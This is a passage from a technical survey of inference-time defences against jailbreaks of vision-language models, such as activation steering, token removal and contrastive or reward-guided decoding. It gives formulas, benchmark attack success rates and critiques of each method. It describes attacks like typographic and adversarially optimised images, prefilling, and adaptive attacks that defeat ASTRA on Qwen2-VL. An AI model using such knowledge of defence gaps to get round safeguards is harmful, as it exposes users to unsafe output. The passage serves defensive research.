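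The first of the full method's three premises is that an aligned model exists with the same base model as the vision-language model, and so the same layers and vector length. This was true of the Llama 2, Qwen and InternLM families, but the aligned model must also be good at refusing. InternLM's chat model was weaker at this, and its directions needed a strength of 8.

InferAligner also assumes that a direction represents the same thing in both models. The LLaVA result is good evidence that Llama-2-Chat's directions kept their meaning through LLaVA's visual training. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026), a study of text models, found that its directions for detecting harmful answers worked only partially on base models from before safety training, with an AUROC of 0.72. The directions from different safety-trained models were almost unrelated to each other.

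The gate reads activations at the end of the prompt, so it also depends on harmful intent showing in them by then. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the answer, so *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* uses a detector that reads activations after the answer has begun. InferAligner's gate may also miss harmful intent in images, because it is set using only text examples.

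### CMRM: undoing the shift caused by an image

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, use the VLM's own behaviour on text as the reference. Their method, CMRM, assumes that an image pushes activations away from the region where the language model learned to refuse. Let h_o be the activation for the user's text and image, h_t for the text alone, and h_c for the text with a meaningless image, such as a blank one. The corrected activation is

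h* = h_o + α(h_t − h_c).

The term in brackets estimates the effect of having any image at all. Reversing that effect should preserve most of the content of the user's image, whereas using h_t itself would discard that content.

The sample-level version computes this difference for each query, which takes two extra passes through the model. The dataset-level version takes less computation because it uses a single direction computed in advance. This is the first principal component of many such differences, the direction along which they vary most. It need not match their average, since a shift common to every query adds no variation. The published derivation adds h_t − h_c, but the final formula subtracts it, which would push the activation further from the text-only one.

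On VLSafe, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 61.53% of requests with their original images and 1.91% without images. CMRM reduced the rate with images to 5.41% in its dataset-level version and 3.15% in its sample-level version. ScienceQA accuracy fell from 68.03% to 65.89% with the dataset-level version and 66.14% with the sample-level version.

The correction has to cover a broad range of layers, and its strength has to be fairly precise. In a separate test, 4.32% of answers were unsafe when CMRM corrected all 32 layers, compared with 16.94% when it corrected only layers 5 to 24. A strength of 1 worked well, but a strength of 2 shifted activations so far that the model malfunctioned.

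Both of the paper's safety sets state the harmful request in the typed text, so the language model still has that request to refuse once CMRM removes the image's effect. In case A, the harmful words are in the image. CMRM might still help there, but these tests don't show whether it does.

### ShiftDC: correcting only the safety component

Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, studied harm that is partly or wholly in the image. They trained linear classifiers on activations to separate safe from unsafe inputs. In the middle layers, the classifiers were about 90% accurate when a caption replaced the image, but only about 65% accurate with the image itself. A classifier trained on the captioned inputs labelled about 70% of the unsafe inputs with images as safe.

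That result raises a concern about InferAligner, whose gate similarly relies on a text-only direction. The gate evidently opened on MM-Harmful Bench, but the typed instructions there may have revealed enough of the harm to trigger it. An innocuous instruction paired with a harmful image would be a harder test.

ShiftDC, the defence that Zou and colleagues propose, removes only the part of the image's effect that makes a request look safer:

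1. It computes a safety direction s in advance, the mean activation of safe text inputs minus that of unsafe ones.
2. The VLM writes a caption of the user's image with the request in view.
3. The VLM processes the request twice, once with the image and once with the caption, which gives activations x_image and x_caption.
4. ShiftDC takes the difference m = x_image − x_caption and subtracts its component along s:

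x_new = x_image − [(m · s) / ‖s‖²] s.

To continue the invented example, let s be (−3, −4), which points from harmful to harmless. Suppose the caption version is at (4, 2) and the image version is at (1, 1.5). Their positions along the opposite direction, from harmless to harmful, are 4 and 1.8, so the image makes the request look safer. The correction moves the image version to (2.32, 3.26), where its position is also 4.

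This always happens, because the formula replaces the image version's position along s with the caption version's and changes nothing else. ShiftDC therefore keeps the visual detail that ECSO discards, but depends just as heavily on the caption. If the caption omits the bloodstain in case D, ShiftDC copies the wrong position. A perturbed image could also distort the caption, as with ECSO, but Zou and colleagues didn't test such images.

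ShiftDC reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's ASR on FigStep from 62.4% to 8.5%, compared with 9.7% for ECSO and 12.4% for AdaShield. On combined images from MM-SafetyBench, the ASR fell only from 70.5% to 43.6%, although the average across the eight topics that the paper lists separately fell from 53.3% to 10.3%. If all topics count equally, the ASR with ShiftDC on the other five must average about 97%. Gou and colleagues left these five out of their main ECSO results. The model answered requests on these topics almost as often when they were in text alone (about 92%).

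These success rates depend on detecting refusal phrases and may be inaccurate. The MM-Vet score fell only from 30.5 to 30.4. ShiftDC was faster than ECSO in the paper's tests, but it still has to generate a caption for every image, including harmless ones.

Zou and colleagues also found that AdaShield's prompt moved the activations of both safe and unsafe inputs towards the unsafe side of s. This is consistent with the general increase in refusals that Long and colleagues observed with defensive prompts.

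### Failure to recognise harm, or failure to refuse

In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea that images hide the harm from the model. They argue that earlier studies used reworded requests such as "perform this activity", so the new wording may have caused part of the effect. Abstract harms such as fraud are also hard to infer from a picture.

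When Wei and colleagues kept the typed request openly harmful, the activations formed three separate groups: harmless inputs, harmful inputs that the model refused, and harmful inputs that it answered. Many of the harmful answers also contained safety warnings. The researchers conclude that the model detects the harm but doesn't refuse. The warnings are weaker evidence than the groups, because the researchers used a list of keywords to identify them and a model can add warnings routinely.

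The defence JRS-Rem uses a direction d that runs from the average activation for refused inputs to the average activation for successful jailbreaks. It measures how the image changes the model's activation and subtracts the part of that change that lies along d. Harmless inputs had almost no component along d, so the correction should barely affect them.

Both explanations could be right for different attacks. The model probably needs help to refuse an openly harmful typed request, as in case B, but may first need help to recognise the harm when an innocuous request is about a harmful image. The two defences reflect this difference: ShiftDC's direction separates safe requests from unsafe ones, while JRS-Rem's separates refusal from compliance among harmful requests.

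### ASTRA: steering away from optimised images

Wang, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Steering Away from Harm*, designed ASTRA mainly for case B. It learns its direction from the parts of perturbed images that cause the jailbreak:

1. An optimiser produces 16 adversarial images.
2. For each image, ASTRA masks random sets of visual tokens, the vectors that represent parts of the image, in 96 different ways. It records how each mask changes the probability of an answer that begins with "Sure".
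3. A linear model estimates how much each token contributes to that probability, and ASTRA selects the 15 most influential tokens.
4. It computes the activation for the whole image minus the activation with those 15 tokens masked, using an empty user question. The average over the 16 images is the harmful direction v.

During use, ASTRA changes the activation h of each newly generated token at one layer:

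h_new = h − α · max( cos(h − h_0, v) · ‖h‖, 0 ) · v/‖v‖.

Here h_0 is the average activation over many ordinary inputs. It is subtracted because activations could all lie far from the origin in much the same direction, and their cosines with v would then hardly differ. If h − h_0 points away from v, the maximum is zero and ASTRA leaves the activation unchanged. If the cosine is 0.3, ‖h‖ is 10 and α is 2, ASTRA subtracts a vector of length 6 in the direction of v.

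On Qwen2-VL-7B, ASR fell from 67–76%, depending on perturbation size, to 5–18%. Both the token selection and the calibration with h_0 were necessary. For the smallest perturbations, ASR was 6.06% with both, 50.00% without calibration, and 46.82% with a direction taken from the whole image. With a random direction, ASR was 64.55%.

Directions learned from text did much worse. A direction from textual jailbreak templates left Qwen2-VL's ASR at 68.18%, which suggests that text-based and pixel-based attacks work differently inside the model. ASTRA's own direction also partly worked against structure-based attacks. On combined images from MM-SafetyBench, the ASR fell from 55.00% to 25.00% for LLaVA-1.5-13B, but only from 61.25% to 40.00% for Qwen2-VL.

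The side effects were small. Qwen2-VL's MM-Vet score fell from 49.13 to 48.66 and LLaVA's from 32.62 to 30.55, while results on XSTest's questions that sound alarming but are safe stayed the same or improved slightly. Qwen2-VL's time per token rose from 27.43 to 27.98 milliseconds, compared with 245 milliseconds for JailGuard, which uses repeated answers.

Wang and colleagues also gave the attacker the direction, the strength and the calibration vector. New images optimised against the defended model reached an ASR of 58% to 69% on Qwen2-VL, close to the undefended rates. The ASR was 30% to 35% on LLaVA, compared with 52% to 56% without a defence, and 14% to 25% on MiniGPT-4, compared with 45% to 54%. Wang and colleagues describe this as robust protection in most cases, which is fair for MiniGPT-4 but hardly for Qwen2-VL.

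### SafePTR: removing tokens and restoring them later

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found that deleting the harmful input from a few early-middle layers greatly reduced attack success. Their defence, *SafePTR*, therefore removes suspicious tokens from those layers only (layers 7 and 8 in LLaVA-1.5-7B), instead of adding or subtracting a direction.

SafePTR adds a short safety instruction to the input and measures the cosine similarity between each token's activation and the instruction's. It drops the 10% of image tokens and the 10% of text tokens that are least similar. Meanwhile, a parallel branch processes the complete input through the same two layers. From layer 9 onwards, SafePTR fills the gaps with activations from the parallel branch, so that later layers have the full picture again. (The published equation appears to swap the two branches, since it takes the removed tokens from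 the branch that no longer has them.)

| Version, LLaVA-1.5-7B | ASR on FigStep (%) | ASR on MM-SafetyBench (%) | MM-Vet score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 51.0 | 52.3 | 30.3 |
| Removal only | 3.8 | 3.1 | 24.5 |
| Removal and restoration | 1.6 | 1.3 | 32.3 |

Restoration evidently recovers the lost usefulness. It is less clear why removal works. Chen and colleagues say that fewer than 1% of tokens cause the unsafe behaviour, and they mark about 0.6% as harmful in LLaVA. But when SafePTR removed 2.5% of tokens, 39.4% of FigStep attacks still succeeded. The rate dropped to 4.2% only when it removed 5%. Either the similarity measure ranks the harmful tokens poorly or many more tokens contribute to the unsafe behaviour.

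The safety instruction could explain part of the gain, because it stays in the input and tells the model to reply "I am sorry" to harmful content. It probably isn't the main cause, since the version that removed only 2.5% of tokens presumably included it too.

SafePTR takes about 4% longer than the undefended LLaVA. It removes the same share of tokens from every input, including harmless ones, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The effect on reading text in images, such as a photographed label, may depend on the model. LLaVA's MM-Vet score for reading text rose from 21.9 to 23.9, but DeepSeek-VL2's fell from 56.7 to 49.9.

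### An audit of several directions

Each of these papers tested its own method on its own data. *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (Yin, Bodin and colleagues, 2026) compared several directions under the same conditions, on five VLMs at three layers each. It used only harmful requests that the model refused when given as text, so it measures whether a correction restores refusals that an image has removed.

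The main candidate was the average shift caused by harmless images. For each prompt, Yin and colleagues scaled this direction to the size of the shift that a harmless image caused for that prompt, then subtracted it at one layer. On 63 held-out prompts at layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, refusals rose from 15.9% to 61.9%. A random direction of equal size left them at 15.9%, so general disruption of the model can't explain the effect. The average shift beat the random direction in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and layer, or 11 after a correction for multiple comparisons.

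The size of the effect is much less certain. A second run with the same model and layer raised refusals from the same 15.9% baseline to 34.9%. Yin and colleagues explain that this run mixed the prompts used to compute the direction with the held-out ones, but that should have made the task easier. In a third run, on 40 prompts, refusals rose from 10.0% to 32.5%. Doubling the strength raised them further, to 72.5%, although the paper describes a plateau.

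The scoring method matters even more. The figures above come from searching the start of each answer for refusal phrases, which gave an average gain of 41 points over all 15 settings. When Llama-3.1-8B judged the answers instead, the average gain was 8 points. The judge also counted evasive answers as refusals and put the refusal rate before any correction at 81% to 95%. If the judge was right, most of the attacks had already failed, leaving little to correct. The two methods agreed on only 43% of labels, but by both methods the average shift beat a random direction in 13 settings.

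The next table comes from the run that compared all the candidates, again scored by refusal phrases. The last column counts the settings in which no other candidate was better on refusals and MMBench accuracy taken together.

| Candidate | Average gain in refusals (points) | Settings where unbeaten (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift from harmless images | 21.9 | 7 |
| "CMRM-like" direction | 17.1 | 2 |
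| "ShiftDC-like" direction | 25.9 | 7 |
| Instruction to ignore the image | 26.7 | 9 |
| Random direction | −1.0 | 2 |

No candidate did best on every model. The instruction to ignore the image did best on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the ShiftDC-like direction did best on Qwen2-VL-2B, and the average shift did well on LLaVA-1.5 and Pixtral-12B.

The "CMRM-like" and "ShiftDC-like" directions in the table differ from the published methods. The "CMRM-like" direction is the difference between text prompts that the model refused and text prompts that it answered, whereas CMRM compares the same text with and without a meaningless image. The average image shift is closer to CMRM. The "ShiftDC-like" direction is the average shift from jailbreak images minus the average shift from harmless images. Unlike ShiftDC, it uses no captions and no per-input correction. The audit's results therefore can't be used to rank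 CMRM and ShiftDC themselves.

The usefulness scores also have a problem. The average shift and the CMRM-like direction have identical MMBench accuracy in all 15 settings, on both a Chinese and an English test, even though their refusal rates differ. Two different corrections are very unlikely to produce identical scores throughout, so at least one set is probably wrong.

### Access, calibration and harmless images

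All of these defences need access to the model's internal computation, so an operator who can use them could usually fine-tune the model instead. But steering needs few examples, and the operator can switch it off.

Each model needs its own calibration. Yin and colleagues exchanged directions between LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B, which have vectors of the same length. The directions were nearly at right angles, with cosines between 0.007 and 0.038, and a direction from one model restored no refusals in the other. Each test used only 20 prompts, and the two models have different base models, so the result doesn't contradict InferAligner's transfer within the Llama 2 family. Calibrating the average shift takes only 50 to 97 prompts with harmless images and a few minutes on one graphics processor.

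Steering a model for purposes other than safety can make jailbreaks easier. *Steering Externalities* (2026) examines this in text models, using directions learned from harmless data, for instance to reduce needless refusals or produce answers in a fixed format. An operator who adds such steering therefore has to repeat the safety tests.

The hardest problem is that the correction also affects harmless images. In the audit, harmless and jailbreak images shifted activations in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.95 at layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B and at least 0.75 in every setting. An operator can therefore calibrate the average shift without collecting any attacks, but subtracting it changes how the model processes ordinary photographs and attacks in much the same way.

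Yin and colleagues suggest using the size of the shift to distinguish jailbreak images from harmless ones, because jailbreak images tend to cause larger shifts. But the position along the shared direction separated them with an average AUROC of only 0.66, while classifiers that used the whole activation reached 0.99. They also tried correcting only inputs whose shift was larger than the calibration median, which kept nearly all the gain in refusals. Since the calibration images were harmless, this rule would still correct about half of similar images.

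The average image shift lowered MMBench accuracy by at most 2.6 points, so it does little harm to multiple-choice answers. But MMBench, like GQA, is a poor test of case C. ASTRA's XSTest results are encouraging for case C, although XSTest's questions are text and ASTRA's direction comes from optimised images. The average image shift still needs to be tested on harmless photographs with alarming content.

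## Correcting the choice of words during generation

Activation steering changes the vectors from which a VLM computes its next word. A defence can also leave those vectors alone and change the choice of word (operation C). At each step the model gives every token w in its vocabulary a score z(w), known as a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p(w) = exp(z(w)) / Σ_u exp(z(u)).

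Only the differences between tokens' scores affect their probabilities. Suppose "Sure" scores 3, "Sorry" scores 1, and every other token scores far lower. "Sure" then has a probability of e³/(e³ + e¹), or 88%. If a defence adds 4 to the score of "Sorry", the two probabilities swap. As with activation steering, a service can still stream the answer.

### CoCA: amplifying a safety instruction

A safety instruction in the prompt often helps, but not enough. Gao, Pi and colleagues (2024), in *CoCA*, amplify its effect. At every step the VLM computes its scores twice, once with the instruction (z_s) and once without it (z_0), for the same image, question and partial answer. The new score is

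z_new(w) = z_s(w) + α [z_s(w) − z_0(w)].

With α = 0 this is an ordinary defensive prompt. The main experiments used α = 4.

In an invented two-word example, "Sure" scores 3.0 and "Sorry" 1.0 without the instruction, so the chance of "Sorry" is 12%. The instruction changes the scores by −0.4 and +0.4, to 2.6 and 1.4, which raises that chance to only 23%. Adding four times these changes to the instructed scores gives 1.0 for "Sure" and 3.0 for "Sorry", which raises the chance of "Sorry" to 88%.

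The premise is that the instruction already moves the model in the right direction, but too weakly. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for LLaVA-7B on MM-SafetyBench, averaged here with equal weight over six harmful topics.

| Image | No defence (%) | Instruction only (%) | CoCA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key phrase as an image of text | 57.2 | 43.3 | 25.5 |
| Generated picture | 25.6 | 22.3 | 18.6 |
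| Picture and key phrase combined | 62.5 | 60.5 | 47.7 |

The gain is large where the instruction alone already helped and smaller elsewhere, as expected from the premise. On FigStep, the average ASR was still 42.7%, down from 76.0%. The defence worked better on the larger LLaVA-13B, where the ASR on written requests about illegal activity fell from 36.1% to 4.1%.

But an instruction that lowers the ASR on its own can raise it when CoCA amplifies it. Gao and colleagues tried a longer rule that listed violence, drug trafficking, money laundering and other crimes. On its own, the rule lowered the ASR on illegal activity from 52.5% to 41.2%. With CoCA, the ASR was 54.6%, higher than with no defence, and the same thing happened with hate speech. They suggest that complex rules produce a confusing difference. The difference presumably includes everything the rule changes about the answer, including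 style and vocabulary, and CoCA amplifies all of it.

Performance on ordinary tasks changed little on two benchmarks, with MM-Vet rising from 31.6 to 32.8 and GQA falling from 61.9 to 61.3. The reasoning part of MME, another test of visual ability, fell further, from 355.7 to 319.3. If a question has nothing to do with safety, the two sets of word scores should be nearly the same, which leaves little difference to amplify.

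That reassurance doesn't apply to case C, the museum label, because the label mentions a bomb and the instruction is therefore relevant to it. Suppose the first word of the translation scores 6 and "Sorry" scores 0, and the instruction changes these scores to 5.4 and 0.6. With the instruction alone, the model refuses 0.8% of the time, which an operator would hardly notice. After amplification, both words score 3 and the model refuses half the time.

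Two related methods for text models use the contrast for other purposes. *TERM* (2026) describes ROSE as using a reversed safety prompt to find and suppress undesirable words, and Self-CD as comparing scores with and without a safety emphasis to reduce over-refusal. The difference that CoCA amplifies is therefore better understood as a tendency towards caution than as a measurement of harm.

*OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on case D, where the image and the question are harmful only together. It tested CoCA on LLaVA-1.5 against HIMRD, an attack that divides a harmful request between the image and the text. The ASR fell from 20.20% without CoCA to 0.33% with it. However, an attack counted as successful only if the answer was harmful, relevant and reasonably detailed, so an amplification that made the answers vague or garbled could also have lowered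 the ASR. The paper reports no usefulness score for the defended model. The low undefended ASR also suggests that LLaVA-1.5 often failed to combine the two halves of the request even without CoCA.

### Immune: a reward model for safety

CoCA gets its correction from the VLM itself. *Immune* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) gets it from a separate reward model, which scores how safe a continuation is, and applies it at every token. ETA (Ding and colleagues) also uses a reward model, but to choose among finished sentences.

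Let π_0 be the VLM's own distribution over answers and R(x, y) the safety reward of answer y to input x. Immune looks for the distribution π that maximises

E_{y∼π}[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_0).

The first term rewards safe answers. The second is a penalty for departing from the original model, and it keeps the answers fluent and relevant. The best distribution has a simple form:

π(y | x) ∝ π_0(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β).

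To apply this while generating, the decoder takes a shortlist of likely next tokens and adjusts the probability of each according to the reward of continuing with it. Suppose "Sure" has a probability of 90% and a reward of 0, while "Sorry" has a probability of 10% and a reward of 3. With β = 1, the weights are 0.9 for "Sure" and 0.1 × e³ ≈ 2.0 for "Sorry", so "Sorry" is chosen 69% of the time. With β = 3, the reward counts for less and "Sorry" is chosen only 23% of the time. A shortlist of ten tokens and β = 1 worked best in the published tests.

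The paper also derives a bound on how far the defended model can fall short. It compares the average reward of an ideal model π* on ordinary prompts with that of the defended model on attack prompts. Combining the steps of the proof gives

shortfall ≤ R_max √[(R̄ − R_min)/(2η)] + β · KL(π* ‖ π_0).

Here R̄ is the average reward on ordinary prompts, and R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards. η measures how closely the attacker must stick to ordinary prompts. The first term is small if attacks must closely resemble ordinary prompts. The second is small if the penalty is weak or the original model is already close to the ideal one.

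The bound limits the loss of reward, so it limits harm only if the reward model gives harmful answers low scores. It also assumes that the decoder finds the best distribution exactly. This requires the expected reward of the finished answers that could follow each candidate token, which a practical decoder can only estimate. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) adds an explicit safety constraint to this kind of decoding, and describes its token-by-token version as a heuristic without an exact guarantee. Its best results came from choosing among whole answers.

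The last term is the biggest problem for a jailbreak defence. In their commentary on the proof, Ghosal and colleagues treat it as nearly zero because safety training has already brought the model close to the ideal. But a jailbreak works by making the model behave very differently from the ideal. If the ideal model always refuses a request and the VLM would refuse it only 1% of the time, the KL term is at least log 100, or 4.6. With β = 1 and rewards between 0 and 1, a bound of 4.6 rules nothing out. Ghosal and colleagues promise "provable guarantees against jailbreaks" in their summary on the conference website, but claim only "insights on why it improves safety" in the abstract in the published proceedings, which is a fairer description.

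The experimental results are stronger than the theory. Against text-based jailbreaks on LLaVA-1.6, Ghosal and colleagues report that Immune reduced the ASR by 57.82% compared with the undefended model and by 16.78% compared with the best earlier defence. These are apparently percentage points, since the paper uses them for other differences in ASR. In the paper's summary of its tests, the average ASR was 52.56% without a defence, 35.03% with CoCA, 24.63% with AdaShield's fixed prompt and 11.51% with Immune. The MM-Vet score fell from 34.07 to 33.75 with Immune and to 27.25 with AdaShield.

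Another experiment found that the same preferences protected Qwen-VL better when used to correct each token during generation than when used to fine-tune its weights, at least on the JailBreakV attacks. The original model had an ASR of 22.99%, and a version fine-tuned on human-style preferences about helpfulness, accuracy and ethics had an ASR of 18.07%. When Immune took its reward from the fine-tuned model and applied it to the original, the ASR fell to 8.58%.

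Immune raised the average time per answer from 3.52 seconds to 4.98 on LLaVA-1.5 and from 1.91 to 4.57 on Qwen-VL. CoCA, which runs the VLM twice for each token, took 7.02 and 7.43 seconds. In the same experiments, CoCA raised LLaVA-1.6's ASR from 0% to 31.37% on requests about political lobbying illustrated with a generated picture. A rule against illegal activities doesn't cover lobbying, so there was no reason to expect the amplified difference to favour refusal.

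### SafeSteer: a probe that picks from the shortlist

*SafeSteer*, published in the Findings of ACL 2026, replaces the reward model with a small classifier that reads the VLM's activations. For an activation h, the probe computes

s = Wᵀ Cᵀ (h − m) + b,

where m is the average activation in the training data, C contains the four directions along which those activations vary most, and W and b are learned. The training data consisted of 200 harmless questions from MM-Vet and 200 harmful inputs from the illegal-activity part of MM-SafetyBench. During generation, the method works in three steps:

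1. The VLM proposes its k likeliest next tokens.
2. For each one, it computes the activation that would follow if that token were chosen, and the probe scores this activation.
3. The system draws the next token from the softmax of the probe's scores. The VLM's own scores determine only which tokens are on the shortlist.

The formula favours tokens with high harmfulness scores because a high score during generation indicates a refusal. The probe was trained to give harmful inputs high scores, but activations during a refusal also score high. When the VLM complies with a harmful request, its activations look more like those for a harmless request.

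A second component changes the activations before the model generates its first word (operation A). It makes an image attack's activations more like a text attack's, using the difference between the average activation for harmful pictures and the average for the same kind of request in text with a blank image. The published formula has a sign error like CMRM's, because it adds the picture average minus the text average, which would move the activation further from the text region.

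The abstract reports a safety gain of up to 33.40%. This matches the largest fall in the results, from 35.20% to 1.80% on FigStep with Qwen2.5-VL, so it is a difference in percentage points on one model and one attack set. (The main text also calls it an average, which the results don't support.)

| VLM | ASR on FigStep (%) | ASR on MM-SafetyBench (%) | MM-Vet score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 42.80 → 23.40 | 37.62 → 30.37 | 31.0 → 27.6 |
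| Qwen2.5-VL | 35.20 → 1.80 | 15.13 → 1.75 | 57.5 → 52.2 |
| Qwen3-VL | 12.60 → 0.60 | 2.73 → 0.69 | 46.6 → 56.0 |

LLaVA gained much less than the other two models, probably because the probe can only choose from the k shortlisted candidates. If none of them begins a refusal, the probe can only pick the least bad one, and *SafeSteer* acknowledges that the answer then becomes safer only gradually. The method can therefore only strengthen a tendency towards safe answers that the VLM already has.

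MM-Vet is also a poor test of usefulness here, because 200 of its 218 questions were used to train the probe as examples of harmless requests. The refusal rate on safe requests in VLGuard is more informative. It fell on all three models, for instance from 21.33% to 15.41% on Qwen2.5-VL, which is surprising for a method that favours refusal-like tokens. The count relied on phrases such as "I'm sorry", so some of the fall may only reflect a change of wording. Neither set is much like case C. A probe trained to separate everyday questions from requests about crime could easily classify a museum label about a bomb as harmful.

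SafeSteer's clearest advantage is speed. Qwen2.5-VL generated 92.97 tokens per second with it and 97.89 without it, and fitting the probe took about two minutes. *TrajGuard* (2026) argues that defences that score candidate tokens still treat safety as a yes-or-no classification, only on a finer scale. It instead tracks how the risk in a model's activations develops as the model generates its answer.

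### SafeCoDe: reading the picture before refusing

Making refusal more likely can't solve cases C and D together, because one requires fewer refusals and the other requires more. *Safety-Aware Contrastive Decoding for Contextual Safety in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) addresses both with a method called SafeCoDe. The paper first gives evidence that VLMs barely use the picture when deciding whether to refuse. On MSSBench, which pairs the same innocent question with a safe image and an unsafe one, Qwen2.5-VL refused 7.33% of the unsafe combinations, and it refused the same percentage when a blank image replaced every picture.

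SafeCoDe's first stage makes the picture count for more. It adds random noise to the image until the objects are hard to recognise, runs the VLM on both versions, and computes

z_cd(w) = z(w | image) − 0.3 · z(w | noisy image).

Tokens that depend on what the image shows become more likely relative to tokens that the model would have chosen anyway. In one example, with a picture of a properly stored pill bottle, the probability of "sorry" as the third token was 5% with the real picture and 14% with a noisy version, so seeing the scene made a refusal less likely. For a picture of dangerous chemicals being mixed, the probability was 22% with the real picture and 11% with the noisy version.

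In the second stage, GPT-4o describes the image and a judge model labels the image and question together as safe or unsafe. SafeCoDe then raises the scores of tokens that typically begin a refusal if the label is "unsafe", and lowers them if the label is "safe". Both corrections apply only to about the first five tokens.

The table shows results for the conversational part of MSSBench, which resembles case D, and for harmless but alarming requests from MOSSBench, which resemble case C. GPT-4o was the judge.

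| VLM | Unsafe pairs refused (%) | Safe pairs answered (%) | MOSSBench requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 2.5 → 30.1 | 99.5 → 97.3 | 7.3 → 6.0 |
| Idefics-9B | 5.5 → 31.6 | 97.0 → 86.5 | 18.3 → 8.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7.3 → 13.6 | 94.2 → 96.5 | 5.0 → 3.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 12.8 → 37.0 | 95.3 → 94.0 | 23.7 → 6.3 |

Few defences reduce both answers to unsafe requests and refusals of safe ones. AdaShield-A raised LLaVA's refusals of unsafe pairs to 16.2%, but also raised its refusals of the harmless queries in MOSSBench to 27.0%. Even with SafeCoDe, the best of the four models still answered 63% of the unsafe pairs. The SafeCoDe paper's headline accuracy partly obscures this because it averages safe and unsafe pairs, so a model that answers everything scores 50%.

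Part of the shortfall comes from the judge. GPT-4o labelled only 73.2% of MSSBench correctly, and a 3-billion-parameter judge labelled 58.2% correctly, not far above chance. With the smaller judge, Qwen3-VL refused 14.8% of MOSSBench queries instead of 6.3%. A wrong "safe" label is worse than no label, because SafeCoDe then suppresses a refusal that the VLM might have made by itself. More accuracy is lost between the label and the answer. With the GPT-4o judge, Qwen3-VL's overall accuracy was 65.0%, about eight points below the judge's own.

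An operator who already calls GPT-4o could simply have it rewrite unsafe answers. Liu and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-VL and got an overall accuracy of 60.8% on MSSBench, with 18.4% of MOSSBench requests refused. SafeCoDe did better on both benchmarks, more clearly on over-refusal.

They also tested their own version of Immune, with GPT-4o supplying the reward. With it, LLaVA-1.6 refused 2.2% of the unsafe conversational pairs, slightly fewer than without a defence. Their main text describes Immune as retrieving stored safety examples, which the published method does not do, so the result may not apply to the original. The result is still consistent with the general problem with case D. A reward model that receives only the text has the same limitation as MLLM-Protector's detector, so ordinary cleaning advice gets a good score at every token.

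The reported delay is 15% to 24%, or about 3.5 seconds for the judge. But the baseline for these percentages already includes the extra run on the noisy image, so the slowdown compared with an undefended VLM must be larger. The user also has to wait for the judge before the first word appears.

### When the opening words are already fixed

SafeSteer and SafeCoDe focus on the start of the answer because it usually determines whether a VLM helps or refuses. Applying SafeSteer's probe for more steps added little safety, and extending SafeCoDe's correction beyond five tokens mainly increased over-refusal. In SafeSteer's experiments, the probe easily distinguished harmful from harmless answers in the first few steps but gradually lost the ability to do so.

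This is a problem when an attacker chooses the opening, because a prefilling attack, or an instruction to begin with "Absolutely, here's", may use up the steps in which the correction works. A refusal at the start doesn't guarantee a safe answer either, as the "However" continuations against ETA's fixed opening showed. CoCA and Immune remain active throughout the answer, so they have more chances to recover. But CoCA computes both sets of scores from the same harmful opening, and the safety instruction may no longer make much difference to the next word.

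Some signal of harm seems to persist beyond the opening. SafeProbing, the defence in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026), tests the model's awareness of harm during generation. On LLaVA-1.5, its measure averaged between 1.48 and 1.74 for three kinds of image attack and 3.70 for harmless inputs, with little overlap. In a test on text, it made generation take 1.12 to 1.48 times as long, depending on the setting. As with LoD, harmless requests that sound alarming would be a harder test.

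### Who can use these methods

None of the four main methods works through an interface that returns only finished text, and Liu and colleagues say that closed models such as GPT-4 and Gemini would require some substitute for direct control. In line with this, Jia and colleagues ran input filters and answer checks on GPT-4o but tested CoCA on the open model LLaVA-1.5. The company that runs a closed model has the necessary access and could build such a correction into the service, but its customers could not add one themselves.

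## Head-to-head comparisons, combined defences and attackers who know them

Most defence papers use their own models, attacks and judge, so an ASR of 10% in one paper may be no better than 20% in another. A few studies run different kinds of defence on the same models, which makes the comparison fairer.

### One sentence against two extra models

In *MM-SafetyBench*, Liu and colleagues compared a safety prompt with MLLM-Protector, which adds a harm detector and a detoxifier to the VLM. The prompt is one sentence before the question that tells the model to refuse anything unsafe and explain why. The table gives the ASR on LLaVA for images that combine a picture with the key phrase.

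| Topic | No defence (%) | Safety prompt (%) | MLLM-Protector (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 77.32 | 5.15 | 0.00 |
| Malware | 70.45 | 6.82 | 9.09 |
| Pornography | 53.21 | 11.93 | 42.20 |
| Privacy violation | 51.08 | 2.88 | 16.55 |
| Political lobbying | 96.73 | 30.07 | 24.18 |
| Financial advice | 100.00 | 44.91 | 78.44 |
| Health advice | 100.00 | 25.69 | 75.38 |
| Government decisions | 99.33 | 46.98 | 29.53 |
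| Average of all 13 topics | 72.14 | 17.08 | 26.11 |

The prompt did better on eight topics and MLLM-Protector on four, with a tie on hate speech. But the prompt's nine-point lead comes almost entirely from health, finance and pornography. Without these three, the averages are 14.0% and 14.4%. On health and finance, the benchmark counts an answer as safe only if the model says it isn't qualified to advise. A prompt can elicit that disclaimer, but a harm detector has nothing to flag in ordinary health advice.

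Liu and colleagues conclude that the best strategy is to activate the model's own defences. One model is weak evidence for this, especially as they found that the prompt helped other VLMs less than it helped LLaVA-1.5. The MLLM-Protector figures match those in Pi and colleagues' paper, so they are probably copied from it. The comparison doesn't measure over-refusal.

### MMJ-Bench: six attacks on six models

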